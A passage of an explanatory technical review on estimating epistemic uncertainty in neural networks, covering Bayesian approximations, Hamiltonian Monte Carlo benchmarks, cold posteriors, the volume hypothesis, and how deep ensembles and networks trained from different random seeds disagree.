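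Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is much cheaper because it estimates the slope from a small random batch of data. In its basic form, each step is

new weights = old weights − h · (estimated slope) + √(2hT) · (random noise),

where h is the step size and T is a temperature. With T = 1 the method aims at the posterior, and with T = 0 it becomes ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGLD usually skips the accept-or-return step. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, name two sources of error: the noise from using batches and the finite step size. Smaller steps reduce both but slow the chain down. One compromise is to vary the step size in cycles, with large steps to travel and small ones just before saving a sample.

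### Approximations around one solution

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The most common choice is the mean-field family, which gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of all the others. The program then learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of learnable parameters, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes. It maximizes

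average log-likelihood of the data − divergence of the approximation from the prior.

A mean-field Gaussian has a single peak, so it usually settles around one solution. It also can't represent two weights compensating for each other. Most textbooks conclude that mean-field inference understates uncertainty. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression it does understate uncertainty about the weights, but on average overstates the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data.

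A small example shows how, and why the size of the model matters. Suppose a model multiplies the same input by P different weights and adds up the results, so that only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. Each weight has a prior variance of 1/P, which gives the sum a prior variance of 1 for any P. After nine observations at input 1 with a noise variance of 1, the exact variance of the prediction is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, again for any P. The mean-field method gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were known, 1/(P + 9). Adding these up gives

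P / (P + 9).

The mean-field variance is 0.1 for one weight, 0.5 for nine and 0.99 for 1,000. The larger models can express no new functions and their exact variance stays the same, but with 1,000 weights the approximation gives almost as much uncertainty as before any data. Odgers and colleagues demonstrate the same failure in the limit of many dimensions. For inputs unlike the training data, the approximation instead understates the uncertainty. With two weights, the exact variance for an input of 1 for the first and −1 for the second is 1, but the mean-field variance is 0.18.

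The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network at a peak of the posterior and measures how sharply the posterior falls off around it. If the log-posterior has a curvature of 100 along a weight, that weight gets a variance of 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a million weights, the full table of variances and covariances would have 10¹² entries, so practical versions keep only part of it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) uses a version that keeps only the diagonal and replaces the network with a linear approximation near the peak.

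SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training after the network has reached a good solution and records the weights as they change. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights and samples networks from it. The Gaussian's spread depends on the learning rate as well as on the posterior, and the Gaussian leaves out solutions that the training run never approaches.

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so the answer varies between passes, and it uses that variation as a measure of uncertainty. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) counts dropout among the methods that give up theoretical rigor for ease of use. The variation can persist even with unlimited data. Suppose the right answer is 2 times the input, and a model with a single weight drops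 that weight in 10% of passes and multiplies it by 1/0.9 in the others. Training with squared error leads to a weight of 1.8. For an input of 1, the model then outputs 2 in 90% of passes and 0 in the other 10%, however many examples it has seen.

### Reaching several solutions

Suppose half the posterior weight is on one group of networks, which all predict "cat" for a new photograph, and the other half is on a distant group, which all predict "dog". The disagreement is 1 bit, but a method that stays near one solution would estimate it as zero.

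Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, can find both groups, but each network represents only one point in its group. Running a Markov chain from each trained network adds the variation around it. Particle methods train several networks together and push them apart. Cheng and colleagues describe versions that separate the networks' weights and versions that separate their predictions. Separating the predictions is safer because networks with very different weights can still make the same predictions.

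### Many weight settings for one function

Swapping hidden neurons doesn't change a network's predictions, so ten neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The posterior therefore has an enormous number of identical peaks, and a method that finds only one of them makes the same predictions as one that finds them all.

Surplus neurons add infinitely many more equivalent settings. Take a neuron that multiplies its input by 2, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies the result by 2 again. For positive inputs x, its output is 4x. Two neurons can share this work if one uses 1.2 in place of both 2s and the other uses 1.6, because

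1.2² + 1.6² = 1.44 + 2.56 = 4.

Any other split with the same sum of squares works equally well. It also leaves the sum of all squared weights unchanged, so a Gaussian prior gives all these splits the same density.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) works out the consequences for networks with one hidden layer of such neurons, assuming that a smaller network of the same type can represent the true function. As the amount of data grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on weight settings that produce this function, so uncertainty about predictions vanishes. The weights remain uncertain because the data don't determine how much each neuron contributes. In a network with five inputs, if two neurons together compute what one could, each neuron's share averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.19, however large the data set.

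Rügamer tested this with a true network of five neurons, fitting networks of 5 to 40 neurons to between 64 and 16,384 examples. The sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution. He also proved that a Markov chain with sufficiently small, smooth steps almost surely never changes the order of the neurons, and in the experiments the chains rarely did.

He counts this remaining uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, although it doesn't affect predictions. It matters to anyone who measures uncertainty by the spread of the weights, because that spread can grow with a network's size even if uncertainty about the network's function doesn't.

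### The large HMC study of 2021

Most approximations had never been compared with the true posterior of a practical network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU processors to provide a reference for such comparisons. Their main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10.

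They used steps of 0.00001 and followed each path for π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, a length that would give independent samples from a simple Gaussian. With their prior, this took 70,248 steps per sample, each using all the training images. They ran three chains of 290 samples, which took about 61 million passes through the data in total, and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain, leaving 720 networks.

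To test whether the chains had covered the posterior, they compared the variation within each chain with the variation across all three. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal, so one chain captured almost the full range of predictions. Some individual weights differed greatly between chains, as would be expected if the neurons were in a different order in each chain.

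The next table compares the methods on ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. "Agreement" is the share of ordinary test images for which a method and HMC choose the same label. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
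| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |

Deep ensembles, which many researchers regarded as a non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to the HMC predictions than mean-field inference did. But a method can match HMC's accuracy and still choose a different label for about 7% of images. Plausible networks can also disagree strongly with each other. For some test images, the probability of the correct label moved back and forth between nearly 1 and nearly 0 within a single chain.

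On the corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single ordinary network and much worse than the ensemble, possibly because a weight that the training data don't constrain has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on the fit, so the weight is random in the sampled networks. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the same weight towards zero. Noise that brightens the pixel therefore changes the outputs of the sampled networks but not the output of the ordinary one.

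HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting when an image came from another data set. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853 on images from CIFAR-100. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881, the ensemble 0.853, and a specialized detector 0.991. Greater uncertainty can help a network flag unfamiliar inputs without helping it classify them.

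### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues reported that the Bayesian posterior of a deep network predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Predictions improved when they "cooled" the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. If one setting of the weights is three times as probable as another at T = 1, it is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as probable at T = 0.1. Cooling to T = 0.1 resembles counting every training example ten times, which is the reverse of the tempering in Safe Bayes.

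For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, temperatures from just below 1/10 down to 1/10,000 gave clearly better accuracy. For a network that classified IMDB film reviews, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had also used cooled posteriors, at least once because of a programming mistake.

Cooling also reduces the reported disagreement. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, cooling to temperature T multiplies the epistemic variance by T, so a temperature of 0.01 leaves 1% of it. If a strongly cooled posterior gives the best predictions, either the original disagreement was too large or something else in the model was wrong.

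Later work has proposed several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Image classifiers usually train on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, which the likelihood doesn't count as extra evidence. When Izmailov and colleagues turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the effect disappeared. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and others in which it persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.
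- **Curated labels.** If a photograph enters a data set only when several people agree on its label, each label carries more evidence than the usual likelihood assumes.
- **The prior.** Fortuin and others found in 2022 that priors better suited to the architecture changed the strength of the effect.
- **The approximation.** Odgers and colleagues show that cooling can help even if the prior and likelihood are correct, because mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty for inputs like the training data. Cooling brings its predictions closer to those of the exact posterior. For unusual inputs, a temperature above 1 can work better.

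Cheng and colleagues tested the last two explanations in November 2026. They combined seven approximate methods with four priors on three image data sets, without augmentation, and varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior made little difference. Lowering the temperature markedly improved mean-field methods, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and hardly affected particle methods that separated the networks' weights. The priors were all simple, with fixed settings, so better-designed priors may still matter.

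The HMC study supports a similar conclusion, since its samples on the film reviews were most accurate at T = 1. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the original effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood. The results without augmentation show that the approximation can also produce the effect. A cold posterior effect is therefore weak evidence that the exact posterior is too uncertain.

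### Sampling in 2025 and 2026

Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training. Sommer and Rügamer report that when ordinary training first finds a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as that training. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) puts the overhead of sampling in its benchmarks at only 25% of training the ensemble. The samples gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than Laplace and mean-field methods.

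Sommer and Rügamer also collect results for larger models. With a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling reached 91% accuracy, against 90% for a deep ensemble. It gave the correct label a probability of 77% on average (geometric mean), against 74% for the ensemble. The largest example used 218 million adjustable weights in Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion in total. Sampling detected unfamiliar text better than SGD (0.95 against 0.80, on the same scale as before) but was slightly worse at predicting English text.

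These comparisons measure the quality of predictions, not how close the samples are to the exact posterior. The HMC study found that better predictions don't always mean a closer match to the posterior. The starting points of parallel chains also bias the samples. If training reaches one group of solutions nine times in ten and the chains never leave their groups, 90% of the samples come from that group, whatever its share of the posterior.

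For large language models, even one extra training run may take too much compute, and the training data needed for a Laplace approximation are usually unavailable. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the trained model. It assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and independent, and measures how much a small change in them would affect the prediction.

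On small artificial problems, the method's ranking of inputs by epistemic uncertainty had correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with estimates from Markov chains. Grünefeld and colleagues also used the epistemic estimate to predict which of a language model's answers were correct, but its performance fell to near chance on TriviaQA's factual questions. The method covers only small changes around one solution, so it can't detect disagreement with a distant one.

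### Drawing weights at random until a network fits

When labels are noise-free, "Guess and Check", the Gibbs learner from Bayesian theory, samples the posterior exactly, regardless of barriers or starting points. It draws all the weights from the prior, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. This is far too slow for most data sets. A network whose predictions are random has one chance in 4.3 billion of fitting 32 yes-or-no labels, and one in 10³⁰ of fitting 30 labels with ten categories.

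Researchers have used sampling experiments to test the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to this hypothesis, among the networks that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of the weight space than those that generalize badly. Gradient descent would then find networks that generalize well mainly because most networks that fit the data do.

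*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two later tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein used Guess and Check with at most 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than those from SGD. They attributed the earlier favourable results to the choice of initialization and loss scaling. Yang and colleagues used a simulation method from molecular dynamics on larger data sets. In many of their models, typical networks that fit the training data did as well as or better than those from carefully tuned SGD, though in one example this advantage disappeared for very wide networks.

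Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, the smallest of which has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. To estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination.
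2. Flip a few weights. If the new combination has a lower estimated count, accept the change. If its count is three times as high, accept with probability 1/3.
3. Raise the estimate for the current combination, which makes the program less likely to return to it.
4. Once the program has visited all combinations about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments.

The method visits rare combinations as often as common ones, so it can count fitting networks that random guessing would never find. It uses the test labels to sort the networks, not to train them. The experiments used three architectures, two data sets of small images, and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient descent over random networks that fit the training data generally shrank as the number of examples grew.

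The counts also fell off steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so almost all fitting networks generalized about equally well. A version space may contain networks with every test accuracy from 0% to 100%, as it does for the CIFAR-10 construction by Zhang and colleagues, and still have almost all its volume near one accuracy. Two networks with the same accuracy can still disagree, because they can make their errors on different images.

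*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses "volume hypothesis" for the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. This is a claim about how training works, and it could be true even if large regions generalized badly. Pakman and colleagues add that volume alone can't explain generalization, because whether a network generalizes depends on the true labels of new inputs. In their view, the more basic fact is that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

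This preference for simple functions can give an error bound. If a random draw produces the target function with probability p, Guess and Check tries about 1/p functions before it stops, so it behaves roughly like a learner with a finite class of that size. For p = 10⁻³⁰, the finite-class formula with a 5% risk of failure bounds the error at about 10% after 720 examples.

The effect of a network's size depends on whether it grows wider or deeper. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the layers are matrices that multiply one another. They proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse as the layers become wider and better as the number of layers increases. They also proved that gradient descent generalizes better than Guess and Check when the layers are wide. An ensemble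 trained by gradient descent may therefore contain better networks than a random sample from the posterior, and the amount of disagreement among its networks may differ from that in the posterior.

### Posteriors from different seeds in wider networks

In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (November 2026), Ryum and Kang tested whether the posteriors from separate training runs merge as networks widen, as one might expect if the solutions themselves become connected. They trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at the standard width and at 8, 16 and 32 times that width. At each width, they fitted six mean-field posteriors from different random seeds and grouped them into three pairs.

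For each pair of posteriors, they moved every mean and standard deviation in a straight line from one posterior to the other. At 25 points along this path, they tested both the network whose weights equal the means and the average prediction of 128 networks sampled around it. They measured the barrier, the largest amount by which the test loss on the path exceeds a straight line between the losses at its ends.

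As the width increased, the barrier shrank for the mean network but stayed large for the averaged predictions. At 32 times the standard width, the two kinds of prediction were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but halfway along it the averaged prediction was less than half as accurate as the mean network.

This happens because the halfway network produces a weaker signal with about the same amount of noise in its weights. In very wide networks, each posterior's mean weights respond almost only to signals from their own network. The input to a layer halfway along the path mixes signals from both networks, so each set of weights responds to only about half of the input's energy. Averaging the two unrelated outputs halves the energy again. The signal therefore has about a quarter of its usual energy relative to the input, which roughly quadruples the noise-to-signal ratio.

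Ryum and Kang checked this explanation by doubling the standard deviations at the ends of the path, which also makes the noise four times as strong. At 32 times the standard width, doubling them reduced accuracy about as much as moving halfway along the path did. At 16 times, moving halfway reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points more than doubling did, so noise within single layers doesn't explain the whole loss. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint, with smaller reductions towards the ends, removed most of the barrier.

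The result may depend heavily on the mean-field approximation. In two control runs at 16 times the standard width, the typical standard deviation was within 0.1% of the value training would have produced if the data had not influenced it. The noise that separates the averaged predictions therefore reflects the prior and the training procedure much more than uncertainty left by the photographs. The study also used only three pairs per width.

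Ryum and Kang did not reorder the neurons before connecting the posteriors. When Rossi and colleagues reordered them in 2023, the barrier for averaged predictions nearly disappeared. Much of the separation therefore comes from the order of the neurons, which does not affect what either posterior predicts.

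## Repeated training: networks that differ only by random seed

The simplest way to find several neural networks that fit the same data is to train one architecture several times with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing it usually produces a network with about the same accuracy but different predictions for some inputs. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several such networks.

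### The deep ensemble recipe

Researchers had long averaged several networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using the same averages to measure uncertainty. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and train it with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is one.
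2. Give several networks different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order. The runs don't interact, so they can take place in parallel.
4. Average the predicted probabilities, with equal weight for each network.
5. Compare each network's prediction with the average to measure disagreement.

One can also train the networks on examples altered slightly to raise the loss. This helped on some data sets, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

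Older ensembles often train each member on a random resample of the data, made by drawing n examples with replacement from a set of n. Each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples on average. In experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, resampling made the results worse, and random starting weights and data order made the networks differ enough without it.

Their measure of disagreement adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the individual predictions from the average. Divided by the number of networks, it equals the mutual information measure with all networks weighted equally. Suppose five networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 to an input being positive. The average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.65 bits, so the mutual information is 0.23 bits.

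For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, of which 4 is epistemic.

On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, while an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were given images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as the ensemble grew, while Monte Carlo dropout still gave confident predictions for some letters. The networks' predictions differed least for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

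### Different runs find different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks' predictions as well as their weights, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. They saved networks at several points in each training run on CIFAR-10. Networks from the same run made largely similar predictions, while the final networks of different runs disagreed much more often.

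They also compared separate runs with methods that take less computation because they get several networks from one run. In one test, they showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Separate runs scored 0.384 on a divergence score proportional to the mutual information measure. Networks from different stages of one run scored 0.153, and random steps away from one solution scored 0.155. Two Gaussian approximations around a solution, similar to SWAG, scored 0.087 and 0.034. Even the sampling method that varies its step size in cycles found less varied functions than separate runs did.

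It is easy to produce disagreement by damaging a network, so Fort and colleagues compared disagreement at equal accuracy. They derived a benchmark from two networks that make their errors independently. With ten categories and 90% accuracy each, these would disagree on

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 ≈ 18.9%

of images. The last term covers images that both get wrong in different ways. Separate runs came closer to this benchmark than samples around one solution, but did not reach it.

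Both the starting weights and the data order contributed to the variety, and the starting weights mattered more. On graphics processors, even two runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for language models with 300 million parameters, varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and varying the data order gave slightly more. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to rank the two sources, but their effects clearly don't add up as independent effects would. A small change to either seems to be enough for training to produce a different network.

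### Paths between solutions

Different solutions can lie in the same valley of the loss. According to Fort and colleagues, two groups, one led by Garipov and the other by Draxler, found in 2018 that the loss rises along a straight line between two trained networks, but that a curved path of low loss connects every pair they tried. The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is u²·x₁ + v²·x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 4. The settings u = 2, v = 0 and u = 0, v = 2 both fit. Halfway along the straight line between them, at u = v = 1, the output is 2 instead of 4. But every point on the circle u² + v² = 4 fits, so an arc of that circle connects the two solutions. The prediction for the new input (1, 0) changes from 4 to 0 along this arc.

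Fort and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They started from points on the straight line between two solutions and reduced the training loss until they had a low-loss path. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predicted labels changed. The networks that fit the data may therefore form one connected region and still make different predictions. A method that explores only a small part of the region will miss much of this disagreement, even if no high-loss barrier separates that part from the rest.

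### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

A deep ensemble predicts

(1/M) Σ p(y | x, hₘ),

where h₁ to h_M are the trained networks. The Bayesian model average has the same form, but covers all models and weights each by its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov, who argue for flexible model classes, regard the ensemble as a rough approximation of the Bayesian average. If networks near one solution all predict much the same, a few networks from distant solutions can represent the posterior better than many from one place. The large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study supports this view, since the ensemble's predictions came closer to the sampled posterior than those of mean-field inference.

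Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method "non-Bayesian", citing Minka's argument that Bayesian averaging gradually selects one model from the class, whereas an ensemble combines models. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two wrong models, the Bayesian average settled on 0.2. An equal-weight combination of the same two models would stay at 0.55, much closer to the true probability of 0.5. But it would also predict 0.55 if the true probability were 0.2, because its weights don't depend on the data. In a deep ensemble, the data affect the prediction only through the training of each network.

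An ensemble also has no explicit prior. A penalty on large weights can act as one within each run, but the share of networks that end at a given solution depends on the starting weights and the optimizer rather than on that solution's posterior probability. Training more networks gives a more precise average over the outcomes of training but doesn't make those shares match the posterior.

### A frequentist account

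Frequentist statistics treats the model as fixed and asks how much an estimate would vary with new data. The bootstrap imitates new data by giving the existing examples random weights and training again. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that with enough data, disagreement among bootstrap models approaches the Bayesian mutual information. For a yes-or-no prediction with true probability p, both are approximately

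(variance of the predicted probability) / (2p(1 − p)),

measured in natural units instead of bits. The same variance counts for about five times as much at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

A trained neural network depends on its random seed as well as its training data. To separate the two effects, Jain and Bates made 25 reweighted versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 25 networks on each, 625 in all. The total disagreement among these networks is exactly the sum of two parts. The seed part is the average disagreement among networks trained on the same version, and the resampling part is the disagreement among the 25 group averages. Jain and Bates also trained an ordinary ensemble on the original data and repeated the experiment on three other tasks.

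The table's second and third columns give average sizes relative to the seed part, estimated from fitted lines. The last column combines them to estimate how much of the total an ordinary ensemble measures.

| Task | Resampling part | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
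| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. On the skin lesion data, which has only 900 training images, an ensemble misses about half of the uncertainty.

The theorem gives less support to this conclusion than the experiments do. It assumes that the data identify a single best setting of the parameters, in which case the seed makes no difference once training has converged. In logistic regression, for example, every seed leads to the same model, so an ensemble shows no disagreement, although the bootstrap and the posterior both show some. The theorem therefore covers variation from resampling the data, not the variation between seeds that an ensemble measures. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for deep networks.

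### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how networks from the same training procedure behave on unusual inputs. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score similarly on ordinary test data. These models may rely on different features of the input, and the difference may only show up once the models are in use.

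Underspecification may give some runs a fault that others lack, whereas a misleading training set gives every run the same fault. If doctors have marked suspicious moles with ink, for example, the most accurate model for those photographs will use the ink, and so will every run. D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification with stress tests, which probe a particular kind of behaviour.

The experiments on photographs used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further for a particular task. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains familiar objects in unusual settings.

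| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The network that did best on ordinary images did not reliably do best on altered ones. Two ResNet-50 networks chose different labels for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same categories. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, because networks that make more errors have more chances to make different ones.

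The medical results are more mixed. Ten networks for detecting eye disease performed about equally on photographs from familiar camera types, but varied more on a type absent from the training data. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy across skin types, but chance could explain most of this. Variation looked systematic for only one of the four skin types tested, with a p-value of 0.03. At least one p-value this low would occur by chance in about one in nine sets of four tests.

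Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs, and their scores on the ordinary test ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. The stress test shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Hospitals order tests in daily routines, so a network can learn from the routine instead of the patient's physiology. Under the stress test, scores fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, networks without the time stamps scored equally well on the ordinary test, so they didn't need the time stamps to do well.

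### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known example from language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started with the same pretrained weights, and only the data order and the starting weights of a small final layer differed.

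On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This often works on the training data, but it fails when subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, compared with 50% for guessing.

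| Sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Extra relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

For the first three kinds of sentence, how far a copy relied on the shortcut depended on its seed. For passives, nearly all copies relied on it, so they agreed and were wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally attractive minima, so which one a copy reaches is arbitrary. Juneja and others later found that the copies that used the shortcut and those that generalized better lay in separate basins of the loss, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

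McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Scores on the standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while results on HANS varied with both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and had almost no correlation with the standard score. The seeds also affected gender stereotypes. When the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

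Small differences in test score between networks may be due to chance in which questions the test includes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this chance from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error across runs was 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain on an unlimited test set, so the choice of test questions accounts for about 93% of the variance. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning was unstable on this task, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance came from real differences between the networks.

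### Language models pretrained with different seeds

BERT is now old and small, and newer studies use models that generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, which together with the original runs give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

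Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across most seeds at a given model size, but individual answers were less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, ended at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two models pick each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and lower final accuracy.

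Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds from the same collection and compared the models' full probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. They found four phases:

- For about 16 steps, all models give every token nearly the same probability.
- Up to about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
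- Up to about step 2,000, they diverge as they start to use the context.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again, except for the smallest models, which end about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions improved throughout training, even while the models were diverging. Around step 256 they agreed closely because none of them had learned much beyond word frequencies, so their agreement at that point isn't evidence of knowledge. At the end of training, they agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but disagreed about rare words more than they had before training.

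Studies from 2026 also find that averages are stable and details less so. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental setting. Most results hardly depended on the seed, but differences between seeds tended to be larger where the models were less accurate. For one marker of subordinate clauses, with an average accuracy of 75.2%, the difference was about three times the overall average. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models kept recognizable traces of their training seed.

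### Ensembles of small added weight sets

Five copies of a large language model need five times the memory of one, which is often more than is available. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, keep one copy and train several small sets of added weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B and A have width 8, they contain 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% as many.

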